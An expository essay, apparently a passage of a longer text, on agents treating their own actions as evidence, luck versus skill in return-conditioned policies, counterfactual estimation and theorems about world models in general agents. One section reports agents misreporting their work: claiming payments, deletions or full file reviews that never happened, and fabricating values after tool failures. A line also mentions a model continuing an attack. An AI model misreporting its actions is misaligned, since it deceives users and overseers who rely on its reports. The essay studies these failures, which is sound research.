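An agent should learn from the effects of its actions without treating the fact that it took them as evidence. If the model finds a frog, the left-hand formula gives zero for both boxes, so it cannot produce a belief. The right-hand formula correctly places the prize in the other box.

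The recordings alone do not show which formula is right. If somebody always put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the recordings would look the same, but the model's certainty would be justified.

The belief update for a POMDP has no term for the probability of the action, so an agent that uses it does not mistake its own actions for evidence. Sequence models predict actions and observations in a single stream, so they can treat both as evidence.

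### Losses that raise confidence

The error can also keep an agent from learning through experience. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model is given all these figures but is not told which machine is best.

Each play changes the odds that the chosen machine, rather than a particular alternative, is the best one. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice alone multiplies those odds by 6.

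| Result of the play | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Odds × 18 | Odds × 3 |
| Loss | Odds × 2 | Odds × ⅓ |

A deluded model therefore becomes more confident in a machine after losing on it. Its confidence rises from 20% to 33% after one loss, when it should fall to about 8%.

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, with 20 rounds per run. Two of the three deluded runs settled on a wrong machine. In one, the model played the same machine 19 times although it paid out only five times. All three runs of the corrected version ended mostly on the best machine. Three runs are very few, but the odds explain why the deluded version gets stuck.

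### When the problem disappears

The two formulas agree if the model observes θ, because the action then adds no new information. They also agree if the expert had no private information.

Rich observations lead to nearly the same result. Suppose the model hears a croak that identifies the frog's box correctly 99% of the time. It will usually pick the other box and be certain of a prize when it should be only 99% sure. This error is harmless in most settings, and Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that many practical tasks may be like this.

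When the fact θ stays hidden from the model, Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*. The model acts, an expert who knows θ says what the right action would have been, and training raises the probability of that action. The model's own choice stays in its history, so it learns that such choices carry no information about θ. This resembles the remedy for causal confusion, which is to ask an expert about the situations an imitator reaches, but here it is needed even if the model predicts the expert perfectly. It also requires an expert during training, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem.

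### Mistaking luck for skill

A related error affects policies that take a desired result as an input. A *return-conditioned* policy, such as the Decision Transformer, learns which actions appeared in recordings that ended with a given total reward, or return. The user asks for a high return to get good behaviour.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain why this fails when chance affects the result. In a simplified version of their example, one option always pays 1 point. The other is a bet that pays 1 point half the time and loses 6 points the other half, for an average of −2.5. Suppose there are 300 recordings of each. All 300 safe choices and 150 of the bets ended with 1 point, so a third of the recordings with that return are bets. A policy asked for 1 point will therefore bet a third of the time, and it will average

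⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17,

although it could have had 1 point for certain. More data would not change the fraction.

Asking a policy for a higher score can lower its average score. If the bet paid 2 points when it won, a policy asked for 2 points would bet every time and lose 2 points on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the policy picks the actions with the best lucky outcomes instead of those with the best average outcomes.

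The policy treats the requested return as something it has observed. Asking for a win does not affect how the bet turns out, but selecting only the winning recordings discards every loss. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such a policy can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on the target does not change the predicted behaviour of the environment. This is always true in a deterministic environment. Most of the standard benchmarks were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem.

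The remedy, ESPER, groups recordings so that a recording's group carries no information about chance events, then conditions on each group's average return. Winning and losing bets end up in the same group, with an average return of −2.5. On the gambling task, ESPER earned the full 1 point and ordinary return-conditioning earned −0.02. On the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 out of a possible 1, and ordinary return-conditioning scored 0.57.

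Conditioning on success can also make an agent too cautious. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of their games, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A policy conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, as if its later choices would be random. But after a diamond it would always choose two more diamonds, so it should start with a diamond every time.

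### Language models that read their own output

A language model's earlier words become part of its input. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the human writing the model learned from, people who named an author usually knew the answer. The model may therefore treat its own guess as good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and later defend that guess.

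Real models repeat and build on their mistakes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that an unsupported claim makes the next claim more likely to be unsupported. It multiplied that risk by 1.28 in the smallest model and 2.85 in the largest, or by 1.08 and 1.71 after a control for how well the model knew the topic. *HalluHard* (2026) found that false citations became more common in later turns of a conversation, and that the same ones often came back. But a gap in the model's knowledge could produce the same false citation twice, even if the first had no influence on the second.

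Better evidence comes from experiments that change what the model sees. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or hiding it, and sometimes adding advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see the first one and 13.1% when it could. With no advice, its confidence was accurate when the researchers hid the answer and 21 percentage points too high when they showed it. Simple copying did not explain this, because on an easy task the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own.

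The model had counted its own choice as evidence, which is the error in the left-hand formula. A tendency to stay consistent with its own past answers explains these results better than Ortega and colleagues' account of the error, in which a model treats its own guess as an expert's testimony. Such a model should give the same answer at least as much weight when it comes from someone else, but the bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model.

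*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's mistakes lead it to make more. At each turn, the model had to look up a word's number in a list and add it to a running total. The researchers rewrote its earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors, then checked whether it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still did worse after a faulty one.

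One explanation is that the model takes a history full of mistakes as evidence of a careless writer and predicts what such a writer would put next. The hidden fact it infers is then the writer's ability rather than something about the outside world. Claude Mythos 5's tendency to continue its attack after reading several of its own turns may have a similar cause, but those replays did not isolate the cause.

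A single sentence in a model's reasoning can change its decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a statement that the model had looked at the grid again and that a different move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where its confidence had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95%. Relying on earlier reasoning is often sensible, because the steps of a calculation contain real information and a model that ignored them could not reason step by step. It becomes a problem when an earlier sentence was only a guess.

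### Reports of work that never happened

Agents also claim to have completed actions when they have not. In one case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a "Pay" button and claimed to see a payment confirmation, although none had appeared. It then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never seen. This looks like self-delusion. In most records of people paying for things, a confirmation follows a click on "Pay", partly because people click it when everything is in order.

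Other false reports need a different explanation. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while cleaning an inbox. It deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Self-delusion could explain why an agent later believes such a statement, but not why it made the statement.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. The agent's history listed the files it had opened, so it had the kind of rich observations that should prevent self-delusion. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewarded agents for appearing to finish their work, but they did not test this.

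Missing information is another cause. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool's response clearly stated that it had failed, the agents reported the failure. Clearer error messages would fix that problem, but they would not help an agent that ignores a clear record of unread files.

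### Does training on its own behaviour cure the model?

In theory, training on its own actions should remove a model's self-delusion. In the box example, a model that trains on its own choices finds a frog half the time and learns to expect a prize 50% of the time. The training data must include the failures, because a model that saw only its successes would remain certain of winning. The model must also be able to tell its own choices from the expert's. If it trains on an equal, unlabeled mixture of the two, it will learn to expect a prize 75% of the time.

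Douglas and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. They trained the model on recordings of experts who knew the whole code, but the correct settings of the last five switches changed from game to game, so the model could not learn them. It still predicted that its guesses would open the lock. Further training on its own games, with the failures marked, reduced a measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18, but it opened the lock about as often as before.

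The results for language models are mixed. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 models on a version of the slot-machine problem, with histories in which one action appeared many times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts cut that share from 70% to 35% when the history had at most ten repetitions, but it stayed high after many repetitions. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this habit, but it tended to settle on the best machine it had tried without trying the rest, which an observer who saw only its choices might mistake for self-delusion.

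In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected by errors in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But removing the history helped ordinary models too, so the reasoning models may have been unaffected because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Kumaran and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, still favoured its own visible answers.

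Reinforcement learning can also introduce a new cause of false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the file reviews they did not complete.

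## Counterfactuals: what would have happened otherwise

A severely ill patient did not get the drug and did not recover. Would this patient have recovered with it? The hospital program has the recovery rates for severe patients, which are 50% with the drug and 30% without it. But those rates apply to severe patients in general, and the program now also has information about this one, who did not recover without treatment.

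A counterfactual is about one particular case, with the same background conditions that produced the actual result, rather than the effect of an intervention across a population.

### Three steps

Judea Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps, as Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*:

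1. *Abduction*: infer the background conditions from what happened.
2. *Action*: set the action to its new value, as in any intervention.
3. *Prediction*: run the changed model under the inferred conditions.

In the hospital's equations, a severe patient recovers without the drug if the random number U₃ is below 0.3, and with the drug if it is below 0.5. U₃ stands for everything else about the patient that affects recovery. This patient did not recover, so U₃ was at least 0.3 and is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1. Giving the drug raises the threshold to 0.5. The patient would therefore have recovered if U₃ was between 0.3 and 0.5:

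P(U₃ < 0.5 | U₃ ≥ 0.3) = 0.2 / 0.7 = 2/7, or about 29%.

A program that skipped the first step would draw a new value of U₃ and output 50%. That is the right forecast for the next severe patient, but it leaves out the evidence that this patient was harder than average to cure.

### What perfect experiments leave open

The answer of 2/7 depends on the form of the equation, and a different equation fits the same facts. Suppose severe patients who get the drug recover when U₃ is *at least* 0.5. Half of them still recover with the drug and 30% without it, so every trial would give the same results. But the probability that this patient would have recovered with the drug is then 0.5/0.7 = 5/7, or about 71%.

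No other equation can give an answer outside this range. We can see why by sorting 100 severe patients into four types and letting c be the number who would recover only without the drug.

| Type of patient | Number | If c = 0 | If c = 15 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 30 − c | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Saved by the drug | 20 + c | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Harmed by the drug | c | 0 | 15 | 30 |
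| Recovers neither way | 50 − c | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Chance that the drug would have saved this patient | (20 + c)/70 | 2/7 | 1/2 | 5/7 |

A trial determines only two totals. The first two types add up to 50, the number who recover with the drug, and the first and third add up to 30, the number who recover without it. No type can have fewer than zero patients, so c lies between 0 and 30. The patient in question is one of the 70 who do not recover without the drug, and the drug would have saved 20 + c of those 70.

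A larger trial would not reveal c, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient under the same conditions. The lower end of the range is correct if the drug never harms anyone, an assumption called *monotonicity*. This assumption may be reasonable for a vitamin, but not for a drug that occasionally causes a fatal reaction.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives such bounds in general and shows that they cannot be narrowed without further assumptions or data. Adding records of ordinary practice to trial data can sometimes narrow the bounds when hidden factors influence who gets treated.

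### Blame, credit and replayed episodes

Questions of blame and credit are counterfactual. Suppose a severe patient took the drug and recovered. The probability that the drug was responsible is between 40% and 100%, because 20 + c of the 50 patients who recover with the drug would not have recovered without it.

Courts face the same problem when someone falls ill after exposure to a chemical. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required the exposure to more than double the risk. If there is no confounding, doubling the risk means there is at least a 50% chance that this person would have stayed well without the exposure. But that is a lower bound, so a smaller increase in risk does not show that the exposure was probably harmless to this person.

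An agent reviewing its own failures has to separate bad decisions from bad luck in the same way. Developers also use counterfactuals to estimate how a new policy would perform before they deploy it. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), by Lars Buesing and colleagues, gives an algorithm for this. For each recorded episode, it samples background conditions that could have produced the record, then replays the episode in simulation under those conditions with the new policy. The average reward over all the replays is the estimate of the new policy's performance. A second algorithm uses the replays to improve the policy.

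Suppose the records contain 100 untreated severe patients, 30 of whom recovered, and the new policy would treat them all. If c is 0, the same 30 recover and the drug saves another 20. If c is 30, the drug harms all 30 and saves 50 others. Either way, 50 recover, so the developer can evaluate the policy without knowing c. But the policy would have prevented between 20 and 50 of the 70 failures, depending on the value assumed for c.

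Replaying real episodes can also correct a model that is right about the mechanism but wrong about how common each background condition is. For example, the records can show that severe cases are more common than the model assumes.

When an outcome has more than two possible values, the meaning of "never harms" is less clear. In 2019 Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed a rule for that case. Roughly, the actual outcome stays the same unless the new action multiplies the probability of some other outcome by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the actual one. With two outcomes, their rule reduces to monotonicity and gives 2/7 for the untreated patient.

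### Using a first inclination as evidence

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a policy that takes the agent's first inclination as an input. In their example, a dishonest casino arranges its slot machines in pairs, one blinking and one not. A gambler arrives at one machine and can stay or switch to the other. Sober gamblers tend to avoid the blinking machine and drunk ones are drawn to it, though none of them realise this. The machines detect whether the gambler is drunk and pay less for the choice the gambler is inclined to make.

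| Gambler | First machine | Inclination | Chance of winning by following it | Chance of winning by doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Stay | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Switch | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Switch | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Stay | 20% | 40% |

The four cases are equally common, so gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time. When inspectors tell gamblers at random to stay or switch, both choices win 30% of the time, which just meets the legal minimum. A learning algorithm that compares the average payouts of the two choices finds no difference and never does better than 30%. But a gambler who always does the opposite of their first inclination wins 45% of the time.

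Bareinboim and colleagues call the general rule the *counterfactual decision criterion*. An agent about to take action x′ should instead take whichever action x has the highest value of

E[Yₓ | X = x′],

the expected reward from doing x in situations where the agent was inclined to do x′. They prove that the best policy of this kind is never worse than the best policy that ignores the inclination. The two are equally good if no hidden factor affects both the inclination and the reward.

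The self-deluded models described earlier also treated their own choices as evidence, but their choices had no connection to the hidden fact. The gambler's inclination is evidence because being drunk affects both it and the payout. A program that chooses using only recorded inputs and independent random numbers would learn nothing from its own inclination.

The criterion is therefore most useful when a program works with a person who responds to things the program cannot observe. In the shop whose manager's orders depend on a hidden factor, an agent that ignores the manager can make a profit on 82% of days. If it asks what the manager intends to order and does the opposite, it can make a profit on 90%.

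### Fluent answers from arbitrary noise

Many generative models turn random noise into an outcome, which seems to make the three steps easy. An engineer can recover the noise behind an observed outcome, change the action, and generate again with the same noise. Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, ran an image generator in reverse to recover the noise behind a picture, then generated a new picture from that noise while a classifier steered it towards a different category. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) applies the same principle to interactive video. The model generated the original video, so it can store the noise instead of inferring it.

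However, the same noise need not represent the same circumstances under a different action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that the noise can be relabelled separately for each action without changing the model's ordinary predictions. In the simplest example, the outcome of one action is a random number U between 0 and 1, and the outcome of the other is either U or 1 − U. Both versions make every outcome equally likely under either action. But if the first action produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 in one version and 0.1 in the other.

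The two equations for the drug differ in this way, and a network could learn either. Both fit training data on what happened equally well, so whether the network outputs 29% or 71% may depend on its design or its random starting weights. Either answer will look equally convincing. More data, a larger network or better calibration would not help, because both equations already predict everything observable perfectly.

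*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that unless abduction produces a well-calibrated distribution over the background conditions, a supposed counterfactual is only ordinary generation described in causal language.

### When physics supplies the missing assumption

For many physical systems, *Counterfactual World Models* proposes adding the model's error on what actually happened to its prediction of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a model predicts that a boat heading east will travel 10 metres east, but a hidden current also carries it 3 metres north. An ordinary model would predict that the boat would have ended up 10 metres north if it had headed north, because the model averages over all the currents the boat might meet. Adding the 3-metre error from the actual trip gives 13 metres north.

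In general, if z′ is the observed result of action a, and μ(z, a) is the model's prediction from state z, the estimate for another action b is

z′ + μ(z, b) − μ(z, a).

The observed result includes the effect of the current, and the difference between the predictions gives the effect of changing the action. This method needs no extra training.

The estimate is exact if the effects of the action and the disturbance add up. It is also a good approximation over short times for smooth systems in which the two act as separate forces. The squared error, as a share of the variation the disturbance causes, is then at most proportional to the square of the time step.

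The method fails when the disturbance changes the strength of the action. Suppose a worn motor halves every movement, so a robot commanded to move 10 metres moves only 5. For a 20-metre command, the method subtracts the same 5-metre shortfall and predicts 15 metres, but the robot would move 10. The method can also fail when there is a sudden collision. If the results of one action vary much more than those of another, the action and the disturbance probably interact. But the method can fail even when the variation is equal, as in the example with U and 1 − U.

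The paper tested the method on images from simulators, which can repeat an event with the same disturbance and a different action. In four simulated systems, the corrected model explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual results, up from 38–46% without the correction. It also found an action that would have reached a goal in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that knew the simulator exactly but had not seen the result.

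### A missing car

Driving models fail in a simpler way if they never receive the evidence needed for abduction. Suppose a vehicle's camera records a car pulling out of a side street, and an engineer asks what the camera would have recorded if the vehicle had accelerated. The usual method gives the model only the new route and the footage from before the car appeared, so the model generates a plausible street, often without the car.

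In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving world models can predict what would have happened on a different route. They built 186 cases in a driving simulator and ran each one three times: as recorded, with the new route (the true counterfactual), and with the new route but without the key event, such as a car pulling out. They scored a generated video 0 if it resembled the run without the event and 1 if it matched the true counterfactual. Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld scored 0.31, although papers introducing models of this kind had advertised counterfactual prediction.

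Zhang and colleagues then gave both models the missing evidence without retraining them. They converted the recorded frames into coloured points in three-dimensional space, moved the virtual camera along the new route, and had each model fill in what the recording did not show. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Almost all of the gain came from showing the recorded points from the new route, and the models' additions mainly made the pictures cleaner.

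The result shows the value of the evidence more than any defect in the models, which had no information about the car. The test is also easier than real driving, because it covers only one second and the other vehicles' movements are fixed in advance. Over a longer period, another driver might brake in response to the new route, and moving the camera would not show that reaction.

To answer a counterfactual question, a language model has to recognise that the question changes the facts and then reason consistently from the changed facts. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that language models' weakness in causal reasoning is clearest on these questions, partly because they train mostly on accounts of what did happen. A question that states every relevant fact has one right answer, so it can test this kind of reasoning. For the untreated patient, however, the recovery rates determine only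 a range of possible answers. A confident answer of 29% depends on the assumption that the drug never harms anyone, even if the language model doesn't state it.

### Do decisions need counterfactuals?

An agent choosing a treatment for the next severe patient needs only the two recovery rates, 50% and 30%. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) argue that such rates are enough for treatment decisions in general, and call using counterfactuals for these decisions "dangerously misguided". Their main argument is that choosing the treatment with the higher recovery rate, given what is known about the patient, produces the most recoveries.

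Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl give an example in which 49% of men in a trial recover with a drug and 21% recover without it. When men choose for themselves, 70% take the drug, and the recovery rate is 70% with or without it. Men who choose the drug and recover therefore make up 49% of all men. This equals the trial's recovery rate with the drug, so men who would refuse the drug never recover with it. By similar reasoning, men who would choose it never recover without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and harms 21%.

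Mueller and Pearl hold that counterfactual analysis is vital because it reveals this harm, which the trial's averages don't show. Dawid and Senn show that a decision rule that gives the harm extra weight can lead to fewer recoveries. If each man harmed counts three times as much as each man saved, the harm outweighs the benefit (63 against 49), so a doctor would withhold the drug from everyone. Only 21% would then recover, compared with 49% if everyone took it.

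Letting each man have the treatment he prefers raises recovery further, to 70%. But working this out requires only the recovery rates for each treatment among men with each preference, which are ordinary interventional probabilities. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that Mueller and Pearl made an unfair comparison by using the records of men's choices only in the counterfactual analysis. It proves that, under their assumptions, the two approaches always agree about harm when given the same information.

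The casino example also supports the objection, although Bareinboim and colleagues present its solution as counterfactual. A gambler could note their inclination, toss a coin to decide whether to follow it, and measure the 45% directly. The figure also follows from the two published win rates. People told to switch win 30% of the time. Half of them were going to switch anyway and win 15% of the time, so the other half must win 45%. In the terms of *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026), this counterfactual is available to experiment, while the one about the untreated patient is not.

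Dawid and Senn are therefore right about an agent that only wants the best results from its next action. The reply has more force if the agent's goals themselves refer to harm. Someone may believe that harming a patient who would have recovered is worse than failing to save one who would not. For the severe patients, counting each harm three times changes the net benefit of treating 100 people from 20 to

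(20 + c) − 3c = 20 − 2c,

so the decision depends on whether c is below 10, which no trial can show. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out the cost of such goals. When the outcome is death, policies that optimise them generally let more people die.

Counterfactuals are also unavoidable when the question is about the past, as in a lawsuit or a crash investigation. Abduction can help with future decisions too, since the current that pushed the boat north may still be flowing when the boat next sets out. But to use that information, the agent only needs to update its belief about the current and make an ordinary prediction for each heading.

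## Whether agents trained without a world model have one

Most of the agents in the preceding examples had a part that made predictions, but many real agents are built without one. Engineers train a single network to choose actions by reinforcing the choices that work, and never train it to predict what will happen next. Researchers call such agents *model-free*. Some are very capable, which raises the question of whether they have learned to predict anyway.

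The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that an agent need not have a world model. He held that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again at any moment does not need an internal copy that may be out of date. For example, a cleaning robot that turns whenever it bumps into something can cover a room without a map.

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however its designers built it. They accept that the success of model-free agents supports the opposing view, that agents don't need a world model.

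### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. A "world model" here is an estimate of those probabilities, P(s′ | s, a). The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input.

A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, and its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in the series. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer.

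The agent can be imperfect. It has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

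|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition has a probability of 0.5, the depth is 101 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a robot must press it ten times, closing the door each time it opens. Before the first press, the robot must commit to one of two goals by moving left or right. If it moves left, it succeeds only if the door opens at most r times, and if it moves right, it succeeds only if the door opens more than r times.

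| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best first move changes at r = 7. An observer who sees only the robot's first moves, and knows they are the best ones, can work out that the button's chance of opening the door is between about 64% and 74%. More presses would narrow the range.

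An imperfect robot gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 10%, it would still have to switch at 7, because the wrong choice there succeeds only 38% of the time, less than nine tenths of the right choice's 62%. With a failure rate of 40%, it could choose wrongly at 7 and not switch until 8.

### What an agent need not know

The bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, and the same depth and failure rate as before, the error can be as large as 0.0047, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still be within the limit. The bound guarantees an error below half the true probability only if the agent can handle goals of depth about 8,900. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents need only learn the more common transitions. This matters for safety because a failure that happens once in a thousand times may destroy the robot.

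An agent that cares only about the next step may need no model. Suppose one button opens a door 70% of the time and another 20%. A robot whose goal is to have the door open at the next step should press the first button, just as it should if the chances were 99% and 98%. We can infer from its choice which button is better, but not how likely either is to open the door. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful bound on any transition probability can be derived from the policy of an agent that is optimal for such immediate goals.

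That result depends on the agent's kind of goal as well as its short-sightedness. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers an agent that can bet either on an event or on a lottery with a known chance of winning. If a robot prefers the door to a 65% lottery but prefers a 75% lottery to the door, its choices reveal that the door's chance of success is between 65% and 75%, even if the bet ends after one step. The drug program made this kind of choice when it weighed a chance of recovery against a fixed cost.

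Another difficulty is that few agents can keep their failure rate under a single limit for every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent chooses using only the present state and the goal, its failure rate eventually exceeds any limit below 1 as goals get deeper. Small shortfalls compound over a long series of sub-goals, much as a model's errors can over a long rollout.

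This weakens one consequence of the original theorem, which is that, in principle, even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have a model as accurate as the one in the example above if it maintains that rate to a depth of 901. Few imperfect agents are likely to do so for every goal.

Lu and colleagues therefore judge an agent one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Where the agent does well on these goals, the bound is tighter, about 0.037 for the same example. They tested the method in a maze of 625 cells. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were at transitions that had passed the test, but it often went round in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed it.

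However, deciding which transitions pass requires a good estimate of their true probabilities from another source, such as a simulator. The agents in the maze also planned with an explicit model built from random exploration, so the test shows that the method can find the reliable parts of a model, but not that a model-free agent has a model.

### Imperfect agents, chance and hidden states

Richens and colleagues also tried to recover models from agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour. They used longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average. Their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at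 which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%.

Nayebi later helped to explain this result by proving a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate over a set of test goals. This version also allows the agent to act at random some of the time.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) still requires the agent to do well on every goal but allows it to choose randomly, provided its failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin at every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is weaker than for an agent that never randomises, and in the standard example the error can be as large as 0.12.

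Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For instance, an agent can be asked to choose between one success and two failures in a row. It should choose the single success if P is at least (1 − P)², that is, if P is above about 38%. Varying the numbers of successes and failures narrows the range of possible values for P further.

The same paper extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the state. Cifuentes points out that this result depends on how the goals are defined. The goals refer to the hidden states and have no time limit. Even an agent that gets the same observation everywhere, and so cannot learn where it is, can therefore do as well as possible by moving at random until it has happened to make enough attempts. It may succeed without knowing it. It only has to know which outcome is more likely, so that it can make the right first move. If the goals referred to observations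 instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities.

Nayebi's result for hidden states is more informative about memory. In the earlier example of a robot in a hotel with two identical corridors, a certain bet might win 90% of the time in one corridor and 10% in the other. A robot that remembers which corridor it is in can win 90% of its bets. If its memory is the same in both, it must bet the same way in both and wins half the time on average. Good performance therefore requires memory that differs between the corridors.

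But this holds only if success on some task depends on the difference. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals don't require. Brooks's cleaning robot succeeds at its own task of moving around and covering the floor. It would fail the either-or goals, because they require a decision before there is anything to observe.

### What "contains" means

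The theorem gives a precise meaning to Zhu's observation that even a policy can count as containing a model of the world, but that meaning is weaker than it may sound.

By the theorem's standard, a robot contains a world model even if it only looks up the best action for each goal and history in a huge table. The table's entries for the button would be "right" up to r = 6 and "left" from r = 7. Anyone could compute from these entries that the door opens about 70% of the time, but the table doesn't list that figure, and the robot never uses it to predict anything.

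Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they explicitly make no claim that the agent uses it to plan or knows what it contains. The model recovered from the policy may also differ from the one the agent uses. If an agent has a good model but plans badly, its choices may not reveal what it has learned, but examining the network's internal activity might.

The result still gives reason to doubt that we can avoid the problem of learning how the world works. Whoever wrote the table needed the information about the door, and so does any training process that produces the same choices. If the training data do not contain that information, no architecture can produce an agent that meets the theorem's conditions. A sufficiently general agent needs the information that an internal map would contain, even if Brooks is right that it doesn't need a separate map.

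Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe, but it is less certain that this would work in practice. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions to estimate, each needing a separate set of goals. The room described by thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion billion pairs of states. Nobody could query an agent about each pair, so a usable method would have to focus on the few transitions that matter.

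### Agents that adapt to change

An agent may pursue many goals in one environment and still fail when the environment changes. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes.

The changes are interventions on the variables in the environment, or random mixtures of such interventions. The agent is told which change has occurred but cannot retrain. An example adapted from *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) shows how the agent's decisions reveal causes.

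Suppose an agent guesses whether a road is wet and scores a point for being right. Without rain, the road is dry 70% of the time. An experimenter tells the agent that there will be no rain with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will hose the road. The road will then be dry with probability 0.7q, which passes one half when q passes 5/7, so the agent should switch from guessing "wet" to guessing "dry" at that point. Someone who sees only where the guess changes can recover the 70% by dividing one half by 5/7.

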